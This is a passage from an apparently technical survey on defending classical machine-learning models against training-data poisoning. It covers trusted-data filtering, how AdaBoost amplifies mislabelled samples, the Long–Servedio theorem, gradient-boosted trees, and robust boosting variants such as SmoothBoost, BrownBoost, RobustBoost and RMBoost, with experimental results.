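TRIM also has a proven guarantee that makes no assumption about how the poisoner chooses the points. If there are α poisoned points for every clean one, and TRIM finds the best possible solution, then the resulting model's squared error on some (1 − α)n of the n clean points is at most 1/(1 − α) times the loss of the model trained on clean data. For α = 20%, the factor is 1.25. The guarantee then leaves out a fifth of the clean points, on which the model could do badly, and TRIM may not find the best solution.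 The attack in the experiments was also not designed with TRIM in mind, whereas newer attacks target regression defences directly.

### Distances from trusted data

*Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) describes a defence that uses trusted samples to define what clean data look like. The defence scores each sample by its distance to its fifth-nearest trusted neighbour in the same class. It sets the threshold at a high percentile of the trusted samples' own scores, such as the 99th, and removes every new sample that scores above it.

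The experiments tested the filter on spam detection, with 54 features, and on telling handwritten 1s from 7s, with 784 pixels. The attack added up to one poisoned sample for every five clean ones, chosen to do as much damage as possible. At the highest level of poisoning, the spam classifier's error rose from 11.2% to 19.5% without the filter, but only to 11.4% with it. For the digits, the error rose from 3.7% to 39.1% without the filter and to 7.0% with it.

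The trusted sets in these experiments, 200 emails and 800 digits, were as large as the clean training sets. A defender with that much trusted data could train on it alone and would expect errors of about 11.2% on the emails and 3.7% on the digits, slightly better than the filter achieved. The method would be more useful with a small trusted set and a large untrusted one, which these tests didn't cover.

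The attack was also easy to detect because it placed the poisoned samples far from the clean data. When Paudice and colleagues flipped labels instead, the poisoned samples had ordinary features and were harder to detect. Flipping 20% of the labels raised the spam classifier's error to 18.0%, and the filter reduced it only to 14.9%.

All of the poison in the 10,000-feature example would pass such a filter. Two clean samples are typically √20,000 ≈ 141 apart, but a poisoned sample is only √12,500 ≈ 112 from a clean one, so it looks more typical than the clean samples do.

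## How standard boosting treats a poisoned sample

Standard boosting gives more weight to any sample that its weak learners keep getting wrong, and a mislabelled sample is often one of those. Boosting in general therefore can't be relied on to dilute poisoned samples, although people sometimes credit it with this because it combines many weak learners and no single one decides the prediction. A defender might hope for such dilution when a poisoner flips labels and leaves the features alone, because a feature-based filter then has little to detect.

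### AdaBoost step by step

The standard boosting method is AdaBoost, which Freund and Schapire introduced in 1995 and describe in *A Short Introduction to Boosting* (1999). It trains on m samples, each with features xᵢ and a label yᵢ of +1 or −1.

1. Give every sample a weight of 1/m.
2. Train a weak learner h on the weighted samples. It predicts +1 or −1 for each.
3. Add up the weights of the samples it gets wrong. This is its weighted error, err.
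4. Give the weak learner a vote of α = ½ ln((1 − err)/err).
5. Multiply the weight of every misclassified sample by exp(α) and the weight of every other sample by exp(−α), then rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.
6. Go back to step 2, for T rounds in all.
7. Predict the sign of f(x) = Σₜ αₜhₜ(x), the weighted vote of all the weak learners.

A weak learner with an error of 0.5 does no better than guessing, so its vote has zero weight. The weight rises to 0.69 at an error of 0.2 and 1.47 at an error of 0.05.

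After the rescaling, step 5 divides the weight of each misclassified sample by 2 × err and the weight of each correctly classified one by 2 × (1 − err). The misclassified samples then hold exactly half of the total weight, so the weak learner from that round would do no better than chance on the new weights, and the next weak learner has to find a different pattern. This works very well on clean data because the samples that remain difficult are the ones that still contain patterns to learn.

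### One mislabelled sample among 1,000

Suppose a training set of 1,000 samples contains one with a flipped label. Every weak learner has a weighted error of 0.2 and predicts the flipped sample's true label, which counts as an error. The sample's weight therefore grows by a factor of 1/(2 × 0.2) = 2.5 per round, rising from 0.1% of the total weight to 9.8% after five rounds.

With that much weight, a single sample can change which weak learner AdaBoost selects next. Suppose one candidate misclassifies the flipped sample and clean samples that hold 15% of the weight, for a weighted error of 24.8%. A second candidate fits the flipped label but misclassifies clean samples that hold 20% of the weight. AdaBoost selects the second, although it does worse on the clean data.

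The flipped sample's weight can't keep growing at this rate for long. After a sixth round it would be 24.4% of the total, and any weak learner that misclassified the sample would have an error of at least 24.4%. The seventh weak learner can therefore have an error of 20% only if it fits the wrong label. Fitting it lowers the sample's weight to about 15%, so a later weak learner with the same error can misclassify the sample again, which raises its weight.

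Freund and Schapire's bound on the training error shows where this leads. The share of training samples that the final vote gets wrong is at most the product, over all rounds, of

2√(err × (1 − err))

which is 0.8 for an error of 0.2. After 31 rounds the bound is 0.8³¹ = 0.00099, or less than one sample in 1,000. So if the weak learners keep their weighted error at 0.2, the ensemble must by then reproduce every training label, including the poisoned one.

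### Why confident mistakes dominate

Schapire (2002), in *The Boosting Approach to Machine Learning*, explains that AdaBoost is a step-by-step method for minimising the exponential loss

Σᵢ exp(−yᵢf(xᵢ))

Adding a weak learner with vote α multiplies the total loss by (1 − err) × exp(−α) + err × exp(α). Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives the vote in step 4. A sample's weight is its share of the total loss.

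In the example, five votes of 0.69 go against the flipped label, so f is 3.47 in the wrong direction and the sample's loss is exp(3.47) = 32. A sample with a tied vote has a loss of 1. Because the loss is exponential, it grows faster the further f moves in the wrong direction. The average loss over all 1,000 samples is 0.8⁵ = 0.328, so the total is 328, and the poisoned sample's share is 32/328, again 9.8%.

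LogitBoost uses a gentler loss, the logistic loss ln(1 + exp(−yf)), which makes a sample's weight proportional to 1/(1 + exp(yf)). This value is one half when the vote is tied and never exceeds 1, so even a badly misclassified sample has at most twice the weight of one with a tied vote.

However, that limit applies before rescaling, and the weights of well-classified samples still shrink towards zero. Suppose 999 clean samples each have a score of 3.47 in favour of their labels, and the flipped sample has a score of 3.47 against its label. The flipped sample holds 51% of the weight under the exponential loss but only 3.1% under the logistic loss. If further training doubles all the scores, its share under the logistic loss also reaches 51%. This is consistent with *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014), which reports that LogitBoost is considered less sensitive to noise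 than AdaBoost but still vulnerable when there is a lot of it.

### Where the dampening claim has a basis

The final vote gives boosting some protection against a poisoned sample. If 100 weak learners have equal votes and one of them has fitted a poisoned sample at the expense of clean ones, that learner accounts for only 1% of the vote. Any ensemble has this protection, but it works only if the poison affects few of the members. AdaBoost passes the sample weights from each round to the next, so a poisoned sample that has gained weight can influence many of the later weak learners.

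The claim is also more accurate for some variants of boosting, which cap the sample weights or use losses that stop growing for badly misclassified samples. AdaBoost has no such cap. Its only limit on a sample's weight after an update is half the total weight, which is 500 times the sample's initial weight in a set of 1,000.

A defender can use the weights as a limited warning. Freund and Schapire show the handwritten digits with the largest weights after 4, 12 and 25 rounds, and for many of them the ensemble's leading guess disagreed with the label. Samples with large weights are therefore worth inspecting, but a correctly labelled digit in bad handwriting gains weight in the same way as a mislabelled one.

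### Boosting and bagging with wrong labels

Dietterich (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, compared AdaBoost with bagging. Bagging trains each tree on a random sample drawn with replacement from the training set and equal to it in size, and gives all the trees equal votes. Each tree's sample leaves out about 37% of the training set, and no tree depends on earlier trees' errors.

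Of 33 datasets without added noise, AdaBoost did significantly better than bagging on eight and significantly worse on one, with no significant difference on the rest. Dietterich then mislabelled a random share of the samples in nine of the datasets, which he chose because at least two of the methods differed on them. The table gives wins, losses and ties.

| Wrong labels | AdaBoost against a single tree | AdaBoost against bagging | Bagging against a single tree |
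|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6–0–3 | 5–0–4 | 4–0–5 |
| 5% | 3–3–3 | 1–5–3 | 6–0–3 |
| 10% | 2–3–4 | 1–6–2 | 5–0–4 |
| 20% | 3–6–0 | 0–6–3 | 7–0–2 |

Mislabelling 5% of the samples reversed the ranking. At 20%, AdaBoost did worse than one ordinary decision tree on six of the nine datasets. The counts are only a rough guide, because Dietterich warns that his significance test finds too many differences. He also added the noise before splitting the data, so the test labels were as noisy as the training labels. But neither problem obviously favours bagging, and the change is large.

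To check the cause directly, Dietterich also recorded the weights over 100 rounds on a dataset with 560 corrupted and 2,240 clean training samples. The corrupted samples made up 20% of the data but soon held about half of the weight. The share may settle there because, when a tree misclassifies exactly the corrupted samples, AdaBoost gives them half of the weight in the next round. Individual trees trained on such weights had error rates near 45%.

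On average, each corrupted sample had 2.5 times its initial weight. The single flipped sample in the earlier example reached 98 times its initial weight in five rounds. Misclassified samples share half of the total weight, so AdaBoost can amplify each poisoned sample more when there are fewer of them. This is a problem for defenders because small contamination fractions are also the hardest to detect.

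A weak learner that tolerates noise doesn't remove the problem. In *Boosting in the presence of label noise*, Bootkrajang and Kabán (2013) gave AdaBoost a form of logistic regression that estimates how often labels flip. This lowered the error on four of seven datasets, at both 10% and 30% label noise, but the ensemble remained susceptible to the noise. Even with a noise-tolerant weak learner, AdaBoost still gives more weight to the samples with the most suspicious labels.

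### The Long–Servedio theorem

Researchers initially blamed the exponential loss for AdaBoost's trouble with noise and proposed losses that penalize large errors less heavily. Long and Servedio proved in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (2010) that no convex loss solves the problem in general.

Their theorem covers methods that build a weighted sum f of weak learners by minimising

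Σᵢ φ(yᵢf(xᵢ))

where φ is convex and never increases, has a continuous derivative that is negative at zero, and tends to zero for large positive values. AdaBoost, LogitBoost and MadaBoost, whose loss grows only linearly for misclassified samples, all use such a function. Take any φ of this kind and any rate of random label noise between zero and one half. Then some dataset exists that the method learns perfectly from clean labels, but on which it does no better than a coin toss when it learns from noisy ones.

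The dataset needs only four samples, each with two features and the true label +1. One weak learner outputs x₁ and the other outputs x₂, so the score is f = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂.

- One sample, the "large margin" example, is at (1, 0).
- One, the "puller", is at (γ, 5γ), where γ is a small positive number.
- Two, the "penalizers", are both at (γ, −γ).

Any positive α₁ with α₂ = 0 classifies all four correctly. If 10% of the labels flip at random and the method uses the exponential loss, flipped copies of the sample at (1, 0) incur a very large loss when α₁ is large, so the method has to keep α₁ small. It can still lower the combined loss on the other three samples by raising α₂. Each unit of α₂ adds 5γ to the puller's score and takes γ from each penalizer's, so the puller gains more than the two penalizers lose together.

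For γ = 0.05, the loss is lowest at about α₁ = 1.27 and α₂ = 2.01. The penalizers' score is then 0.05 × (1.27 − 2.01) = −0.037, so the method misclassifies both. These two errors add little loss, and avoiding them would increase the loss on the few examples with flipped labels.

Long and Servedio also proved that two common safeguards fail. The first is early stopping, which fails because, for any fixed number of rounds, some dataset still defeats the method. The second is a limit, set in advance, on the sum of the votes' sizes. When the scores are all close to zero, the loss is almost a straight line, so the method gains about as much from raising the score of a correct sample as from repairing a wrong one. Long and Servedio exploit this with two groups of samples, where raising one group's scores lowers the other's, and the method misclassifies the slightly smaller group.

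They then tested whether the problem also appears with weak learners that output only yes or no. They generated 100 datasets, each with 4,000 samples and 21 features, in which a majority vote of the features always matched the label, before flipping 10% of the labels. After 100 rounds, the average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost.

### What the theorem leaves open

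Random label noise is the weakest of the standard corruption models, so this failure doesn't require a clever adversary. But Long and Servedio chose the clean data to make boosting fail for a given loss and noise rate. A poisoner can't choose the defender's clean data, and the theorem doesn't show how badly boosting will do once that data is poisoned.

It also doesn't apply to non-convex losses or to methods that arrange weak learners in a branching program, a structure similar to a decision tree. Some branching-program methods provably tolerate random label noise at any rate below one half. Long and Servedio add that boosting with limited sample weights can tolerate even malicious noise, at rates that depend on γ.

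In *What killed the Convex Booster?*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) argue that many later papers drew the wrong lesson. They built a boosting method that minimises a convex loss and can produce either weighted sums or decision trees. On the Long–Servedio data it can fail with weighted sums, but with trees it learns the correct labels at any noise rate below one half. A tree can put each of the three distinct points in its own leaf (an end point of the tree, which makes one prediction). Correct labels outnumber flipped ones in every leaf, so each leaf can predict the correct label independently of the others.

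This matters because most people who use boosting today use trees. However, Mansour and colleagues assume that the training data cover every possible input, so their result doesn't address predictions on new inputs. It also depends on the noise being random. A poisoner who can choose which labels to flip can concentrate on a region with few honest samples, so that poisoned samples become the majority in that region's leaves.

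### Measurements on gradient-boosted trees

Gradient boosting, the basis of the widely used packages XGBoost and LightGBM, replaces AdaBoost's weights with gradients. Each new tree predicts how much every sample's score should change to reduce the loss. With squared error, this is the residual, which has no upper limit. With the usual loss for two classes, it is the label (0 or 1) minus the predicted probability, so it can't exceed 1 in size. *ITBoost* (2026) argues that the modern packages have become faster and easier to use but all still depend on gradient size, which leaves them susceptible to wrong labels.

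In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, Bhargava and Stamp (2025) tested three gradient-boosting methods (XGBoost, LightGBM and an ordinary gradient boosting machine, or GBM) and a random forest, which is a form of bagging. They used 8,054 malware samples from seven families and randomly flipped between 10% and 100% of the training labels in each family. With clean labels, all four models reached about 98% accuracy or more.

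The GBM held up well against flipped labels, while XGBoost and LightGBM were far less robust and performed almost identically. The random forest was slightly worse still, and its accuracy fell almost linearly until about 60% of the labels were wrong. This doesn't match Dietterich's ranking, in which bagging did best.

Tree size is a plausible cause, though Bhargava and Stamp don't isolate one. Random forests usually grow trees until each leaf is nearly pure, so a leaf can hold a single sample with a flipped label. GBMs usually combine very shallow trees, whose leaves average over many samples. If this is the reason, tree size can matter more than whether the method uses boosting or bagging.

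Their random flips are also much easier to withstand than flips an attacker chooses. If flipped labels are spread evenly over the six other families, the true label remains the most common in each family until 86% of that family's labels are wrong. An attacker who changed labels to a single wrong family would need to flip only half of them.

For regression, *Robust XGBoosting for Regression* (2026) reports from exploratory tests that LightGBM is considerably more vulnerable to outliers than XGBoost, even with robust losses. The two performed alike on the malware labels, where gradients are bounded. The difference in regression may be because LightGBM always splits the leaf that reduces the loss most, and an extreme target value makes its leaf more likely to be chosen, whereas XGBoost by default grows its trees level by level.

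*Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori, 2024) presents an attack on single decision trees that searches for the most damaging labels to flip. It runs quickly because one flipped label rarely changes the split at the top of a tree and usually affects only a small branch near the bottom. The paper extends the attack to random forests, where each tree trains independently and damage to one doesn't spread to the others. In gradient boosting, however, each tree fits the errors left by the trees before it, so a change in one small branch alters the training targets of all the later trees.

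### Shrinkage, subsampling and early stopping

Gradient boosting packages offer three common settings that make the model fit individual samples more slowly. Bhargava and Stamp varied the share of flipped labels but not these settings, so the main reason to expect the settings to help against poisoning is how they work.

*Shrinkage* multiplies each tree's contribution by a learning rate ν, such as 0.1. Suppose a poisoned sample in a regression task has a residual r, and every tree puts it in a leaf of its own. With ν = 0.1, each round removes a tenth of the remaining residual, which leaves (1 − ν)ᵀ × r after T rounds. That is 35% of r after 10 rounds but only 0.5% after 50. Shrinkage therefore delays fitting the poisoned value, but the model still fits it almost exactly after enough rounds.

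*Subsampling* trains each tree on a random part of the data. If each tree uses half of the samples, about half of the trees don't train on the poisoned one, and on average 8% of its residual remains after 50 rounds. Bagging also leaves the poisoned sample out of some trees, but in boosting with subsampling, a tree that didn't train on it still fits errors left by trees that did.

*Early stopping* ends training when the loss on a separate validation set stops falling. It can make the other two settings useful, because the ensemble tends to learn broad patterns before it fits isolated samples. But if the validation set comes from the same poisoned source, fitting a consistent pattern of wrong labels also lowers the validation loss, and training continues. Bootkrajang and Kabán similarly warn that cross-validation is unreliable for tuning a boosting method on noisy labels unless the defender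 has a trusted validation set. But a trusted set contains no triggers, so its loss does not indicate that training should stop when the ensemble is learning a backdoor.

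## Boosting methods that limit the influence of a sample

AdaBoost can give a single mislabelled sample among 1,000 almost a tenth of the total weight within five rounds. Some boosting methods prevent this by capping the weights, and others stop fitting samples that stay badly misclassified. For regression, several methods replace averages with medians.

### Capped weights

MadaBoost, which Domingo and Watanabe published in 2000, makes a small change to AdaBoost. For a sample with label y and current score f(x), it replaces the weight exp(−yf(x)) with

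min(1, exp(−yf(x)))

so a misclassified sample never weighs more than it did at the start. As with LogitBoost, its share of the total can still grow as other samples' weights shrink. A guarantee therefore also needs a rule for when to stop.

Servedio (2003), in *Smooth Boosting and Learning with Malicious Noise*, built such a rule into a method called SmoothBoost. It assumes that every weak learner has a weighted error of at most ½ − γ, where γ is its advantage over guessing. The defender chooses a limit κ between 0 and 1. Given m training samples labelled +1 or −1, SmoothBoost works as follows.

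1. Give every sample a weight M = 1 and a running total N = 0.
2. Divide the weights by their sum and train a weak learner h on the weighted samples.
3. Add yh(x) − θ to each sample's running total, where θ = γ/(2 + γ). The total rises when h is right and falls when it is wrong.
4. Set M = 1 if N is negative, and M = (1 − γ)^(N/2) otherwise.
5. Go back to step 2, unless the average of the M values has fallen below κ.
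6. Predict the sign of the average of all the weak learners' outputs.

Each sample's weight M is at most 1, and the weights add up to at least κm while the method is running. A sample's share of the total weight is therefore at most 1/(κm), which is 1/κ times the average share. Boosting with a cap of this kind is called smooth boosting.

SmoothBoost's weights also change far more gradually than AdaBoost's. After five rounds with a weighted error of 0.2 in each, AdaBoost gives a sample that every weak learner got wrong 1,024 times the weight of one that every weak learner got right. SmoothBoost, with γ = 0.3, gives it 2.2 times the weight.

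Servedio proved that SmoothBoost stops after fewer than

2/(κγ²√(1 − γ))

rounds, and that the final vote then misclassifies less than a share κ of the training samples. The second part follows from the stopping rule. Any sample that the final vote gets wrong has a negative running total and so has M = 1. If a share κ of the samples were wrong, the average M would be at least κ, and the method would not have stopped.

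### How much weight the poison can carry

Suppose a poisoner controls a share η of the training samples. There are ηm of them, and each holds at most 1/(κm) of the weight, so together they hold at most

ηm × 1/(κm) = η/κ

With η = 1% and κ = 0.1, this is 10%. Servedio uses the same numbers to introduce smooth boosting, with a weak learner that can tolerate 10% noise. If the booster gave a sample up to 20 times the average weight instead of 10, the weak learner could receive 20% noise and fail.

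Suppose the best available weak learner misclassifies 40% of the clean weight and every poisoned sample. If the poisoned samples hold 10% of the total weight, the observed error is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 46%, which is still better than guessing. If they hold 20%, the observed error is 52%, and boosting no longer has a weak learner that beats guessing.

The same κ also limits accuracy. To get the training error below κ, the booster would have to concentrate on fewer than κm misclassified samples, and their weights would break the cap. If a share η of the samples is poisoned and the weak learner can tolerate poison with at most a share τ of the weight, κ must be at least η/τ. The guarantee is therefore useful only when poison is rare. For τ = 10%, the lowest training error it can promise is 1% when 0.1% of the samples are poisoned, 10% when 1% are poisoned, and 50%, which is no better than guessing,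 when 5% are poisoned.

With 1% malicious noise, SmoothBoost's 10% error is about ten times the best that any method can guarantee. Most of the gap comes from the weak learner's low tolerance for noise. Servedio showed that the cap can't be much tighter, because a booster with the same accuracy guarantee and a cap 64 times lower could learn at noise rates where Kearns and Li had already proved learning impossible.

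The guarantee also covers only the number of errors, not which samples the ensemble gets wrong. An ensemble that has fitted every poisoned sample and learned a backdoor from them can still satisfy it.

### What the guarantee requires

SmoothBoost needs a weak learner that provably works on poisoned data. Servedio gives one for linear classifiers. This learner multiplies each sample's features by its label and averages the results using the sample weights. The average points roughly from the negative class towards the positive one. If no sample's features can be larger than some R, a cap on the weights limits how far poisoned samples can move this average.

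The proof covers only very low noise rates. Suppose every clean sample lies at least 0.2R from the true boundary, and the defender wants an error of at most 10%. The proof then allows a malicious noise rate of 0.1 × 0.2/32, or about one sample in 1,600, and bounds the number of rounds at about 33,000. Worst-case proofs often give pessimistic constants, but Servedio ran no experiments to show how much more noise the method tolerates in practice.

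SmoothBoost also takes more rounds than AdaBoost. With γ = 0.1, the bound for a training error of 10% is 2,108 rounds for SmoothBoost and 113 for AdaBoost. For a training error of 1%, the bounds are 21,082 and 226. According to *Efficient, Noise-Tolerant, and Private Learning via Boosting* (2020), Barak and colleagues closed this gap in 2009. Their method makes a multiplicative update, like AdaBoost, then replaces the weights with the closest set that obeys the cap. *QuantumBoost* (2025) describes smooth boosting with this lower round count as practical for data with malicious noise.

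The cap makes the weak learner's task easier in one respect, because the learner has to succeed only on distributions that obey the cap. *The Sample Complexity of Smooth Boosting* (2024) notes that for some problems, such as learning logical formulas made of ORs of ANDs, weak learners are known only for such distributions.

MadaBoost's failure on the Long–Servedio data, where 10% of the labels were flipped at random, may seem to contradict all this. The weak learners there are 21 single features, and on most clean samples only 11 of them agree with the label. The majority vote therefore wins by just one vote in 21 on these samples, but it can lose by all 21 on a flipped one. If flipped samples hold a share p of the weight, some feature is sure to beat guessing only while

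(1 − p)/21 − p > 0

which means that p must be below 1/22, or 4.5%. The flipped samples already hold 10% of the weight before boosting begins, so no choice of κ satisfies the condition.

Servedio's proof covers malicious noise, and Blanc and colleagues recently extended it to nasty noise, where the adversary also chooses which samples to replace. They showed that if a problem has an efficient weak learner that tolerates malicious noise on every distribution, it also has an efficient, accurate learner that tolerates nasty noise. Tolerating nasty noise matters for data poisoning because an attacker who can alter a stored dataset will replace the samples that help the attack most.

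*Optimally-Smooth Adaptive Boosting and Application to Agnostic Learning* (Gavinsky, 2003) applies smooth boosting to agnostic noise, where an adversary may flip any labels, as long as they make up less than half of the total. It derives a lower limit on the final error that boosting can reach in this setting, and a smooth method that comes within a constant factor of that limit. The method is also adaptive, meaning that it adjusts to the accuracy of each weak learner, whereas SmoothBoost needs γ in advance.

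### Boosting under Massart noise

*Boosting in the Presence of Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2021) gave the first efficient booster for Massart noise, where each sample's label is flipped with probability at most η. It also explained why capping the sample weights isn't enough.

A weak learner for Massart noise only has to work if the correct label is the more common one at every point. Boosting can destroy this property. Suppose copies of the same point x appear with both labels, a share η of them wrong, and the ensemble's score at x is v in favour of the correct label. With MadaBoost's weights, the wrong copies keep a weight of 1 while the correct ones shrink to exp(−v). The wrong copies then hold a share

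η/(η + (1 − η)exp(−v))

of the weight at x. For η = 10%, this is 23% at v = 1 and passes 50% at v = 2.2. Beyond that, most of the weight at x is on the wrong label, although no single sample has exceeded the cap.

Diakonikolas and colleagues solve this by leaving out points with large scores. If the weak learner can cope with noise up to ½ − α, the threshold for leaving out a point is

s = ln((1 − η)/(η + c)), with c = 4ηα/(1 − 2α)

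For η = 10% and α = 0.05, s is 2.0, and at that value wrong copies hold exactly 45% of the weight. Both labels of the point must be removed because the booster can't determine which is correct.

The weak learner now gets no information about the points left out, and the ensemble may be wrong about them. The booster therefore measures the ensemble's error on these points after each round. If the error is above η plus a small allowance, the ensemble is overconfident, so the booster moves all their scores towards zero, which brings the points back into training. The booster stops when little weight is left in training.

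The resulting classifier disagrees with the observed labels at a rate close to η. This can be far worse than the best possible classifier, since η is only the maximum flipping rate. If a poisoner flips 10% of the labels in one small region and none elsewhere, the guarantee is still only about 10% over all the data. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient booster can guarantee a rate much below η if it accesses the weak learner only through its outputs, even when very few samples are noisy. Kalai and Servedio (2005), in *Boosting in the Presence of Noise*, had proved a similar limit for random label noise, but in that setting a share η of the labels is actually wrong.

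The method has no experimental results yet, and its Massart noise model excludes a basic attack in which a poisoner picks certain samples and always flips their labels. Those samples have a flipping probability of 1, which Massart noise doesn't allow. Tolerance for one kind of noise also doesn't automatically carry over to another. Agnostic noise is harder to handle than Massart noise, but a booster for agnostic noise needs a weak learner that tolerates it too, and for many problems nobody has an efficient one.

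### Giving up on hopeless samples

Capped boosting still gives a sample that keeps being misclassified the highest weight allowed. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (Freund, 2009) describes a family of methods that reduce such a sample's weight again.

The oldest, Boost-by-Majority, fixes the number of rounds in advance and gives every weak learner one vote. A sample that is 30 votes behind with 20 rounds left can't be recovered, so any weight on it is wasted. BrownBoost keeps this idea but gives better weak learners larger votes. It replaces the count of rounds with a clock t that runs from 0 to 1 and moves forward by a different amount in each round. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* gives its loss for a sample with margin s = yf(x), which is positive when the sample is correctly classified:

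½ · [1 − erf((s + 2√β(1 − t))/√(2(1 − t)))]

Here erf is the error function. This is the probability that the sample ends up misclassified if its margin follows a random walk from now on, with a steady drift of 2√β towards the correct side. The sample's weight is the rate at which a small improvement in its margin would lower that probability, which is proportional to

exp(−(s + 2√β(1 − t))²/(2(1 − t)))

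A sample far on the wrong side of the decision boundary will almost certainly still be misclassified when boosting ends. A small improvement hardly changes that likelihood, so the sample gets a weight close to zero. A sample far on the correct side also gets a weight close to zero, because it will almost certainly stay correctly classified.

The table compares these weights with those of other methods, using β = 0.25 for BrownBoost. The methods measure margins on different scales, so only the shapes are comparable.

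| Margin | AdaBoost | LogitBoost | MadaBoost | BrownBoost, t = 0.5 | BrownBoost, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| −1 | 2.7 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 7.4 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.11 | 0 |
| −3 | 20 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.002 | 0 |

In BrownBoost, a misclassified sample with a margin of −1 still gets a high weight halfway through training. If its margin hasn't improved by t = 0.9, its weight is almost zero.

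The defender has to choose β, which sets the final training error. At the start, every sample has a margin of zero and, for β = 0.25, a loss of 0.159. BrownBoost sets each vote and each step of the clock so that the average loss stays the same. At the end, every sample's loss is 0 or 1, so an average of 0.159 means that 15.9% of the training samples are misclassified. With a target error of zero, BrownBoost becomes AdaBoost.

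RobustBoost, Freund's newer version, has the same kind of bell-shaped weights but tries to give most samples a margin above some goal θ rather than just above zero. It also keeps pulling the scores towards zero so that they can't reach the goal just by growing. The defender sets both θ and the target error, along with a third parameter that Freund fixes at 0.1 for numerical stability. If the target error is too low, the method never finishes, so Freund recommends searching for the lowest target at which it finishes in a reasonable number of rounds.

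A cap on each sample's share of the total weight protects SmoothBoost, but Servedio noted that it was unclear whether BrownBoost has such a limit. As BrownBoost lowers the weights of samples it keeps misclassifying and of those it reliably classifies correctly, the remaining weight could concentrate on the few near the boundary.

### What giving up costs

A rare but valid case can look like a mislabelled one. If 2% of honest customers behave unlike everyone else, the early weak learners will probably misclassify them, and their margins will fall just as those of flipped samples do. A method with a target error of 10% can ignore the whole group and still meet its target. Freund measured errors over the whole test set and over the samples with confident predictions, but neither measurement would show whether this had happened.

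Setting the target also requires an estimate of how many labels are wrong. In Freund's experiments, the target was four or five percentage points above the true share of flipped labels. With a much higher target, the method stops trying to fit some clean samples, and with a lower one it has to fit some poisoned samples. Freund chose θ by cross-validation, so a defender would also need trusted validation labels.

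Bootkrajang and Kabán tried to estimate the amount of noise during training. Their method, rBoost, replaces AdaBoost's loss for a sample labelled +1 with

(1 − p) · exp(−f) + p · exp(f)

where p is the estimated probability that the label is wrong. For p = 0.3, this is lowest at f = 0.42, so rBoost penalises scores that agree too strongly with a doubtful label. When they flipped 30% of the labels, at different rates in the two classes, the average error over seven datasets was 17.5% if rBoost knew the true flipping rates. If it had to estimate them, the error was 23.0%, almost the same as AdaBoost's 23.1% with the same weak learner.

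As few as 20 samples with labels known to be correct greatly improved the estimates, and on one dataset they reduced rBoost's error from 23.8% to 15.7%. All of the label flips were random, and Bootkrajang and Kabán say that malicious noise may need different treatment.

### Random flips and chosen flips

Freund tested RobustBoost on two synthetic problems with randomly flipped labels. On the Long–Servedio data, with 10% of the labels flipped, he compared each method's predictions on the training samples with the original labels. AdaBoost got 24.3% wrong, LogitBoost 22.6%, and RobustBoost 5.5%, or 0.9% with θ = 0.2. RobustBoost had reduced the weight of the easiest samples almost to zero, whether or not their labels were flipped, which let it learn from the difficult ones.

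The second problem has 20 features, and the label depends on whether the first five add up to at least 2.5. With 10% of the training labels flipped, the error rates on new samples, again measured against correct labels, were 11.5% for AdaBoost, 7.1% for LogitBoost and 4.3% for RobustBoost. With 20% flipped, they were 15.6%, 11.2% and 6.5%. Freund called for more tests, including some on real data.

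Mazuelas and Álvarez (2025), in *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees*, have since compared nine boosting methods on eight real datasets. They flipped 10% or 20% of the training labels, either at random or adversarially. The adversary trained LogitBoost on the clean labels, then flipped the labels of the samples that the trained model classified with the largest margins. The table averages their reported errors, in per cent, over the eight datasets.

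| Method | Clean | 10% random | 20% random | 10% chosen | 20% chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 18.3 | 22.3 | 26.9 | 26.4 | 34.8 |
| LogitBoost | 18.7 | 21.9 | 26.3 | 25.6 | 35.0 |
| BrownBoost | 19.9 | 22.4 | 26.4 | 25.5 | 33.8 |
| RobustBoost | 19.5 | 22.5 | 26.8 | 26.6 | 34.8 |
| XGBoost, squared loss | 21.4 | 23.3 | 24.3 | 22.5 | 29.9 |
| RMBoost | 17.9 | 19.7 | 23.4 | 21.1 | 26.6 |

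RobustBoost was no better than AdaBoost under either kind of noise, and chosen label flips did much more damage than random ones. Mazuelas and Álvarez ran every method with its default settings, which may have hurt RobustBoost and BrownBoost because their target error should be set to suit the data. But the chosen flips affected samples that a model trained on clean data would place far on the correct side of the boundary, so methods that stop trying to fit hopeless samples should have handled them easily. A likely explanation is that the flips were concentrated in the clearest parts of each class, where the wrong labels formed a consistent pattern that the ensemble learned instead of discounting those samples.

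XGBoost with squared loss was the least accurate of the six on clean labels but the second most accurate once 20% were flipped. Squared loss doesn't limit the influence of a misclassified sample, but it resists random noise because the best score at a point is the average of the labels there. If every label at a point is 1 and 10% are flipped to −1, the average falls to 0.8 and keeps its sign. This argument doesn't cover flips chosen by an attacker, so the good results against those may have more to do with the type of tree or other settings.

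RMBoost is Mazuelas and Álvarez's own method. It keeps every score between −½ and ½, so no sample can ever be far on the wrong side. Within those limits, it maximises

(1/n) Σᵢ yᵢf(xᵢ) − λ Σ|μ|

where n is the number of training samples, the μ values are the weak learners' votes, and λ is a penalty on large votes. This is equivalent to minimising the worst-case error over all data distributions on which each weak learner's average agreement with the labels is within λ of the agreement observed in training.

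Poisoned labels can therefore affect RMBoost only by changing these averages. With 1,000 samples, flipping one label changes each average by at most 0.002. The default λ is 1/√n, or 0.032, so the averages stay within λ of their original values after any 15 flips. But λ also has to allow for ordinary sampling error, which leaves a smaller allowance for flips. The published error bounds cover adversarial label flips but not altered features, and they grow with the share of flipped labels. In the experiments, the adversary chose flips to mislead LogitBoost, so the results don't show how RMBoost would perform against an attacker who targeted it. RMBoost also solves an optimisation problem in every round, which becomes slow with many samples.

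### Medians in boosted regression

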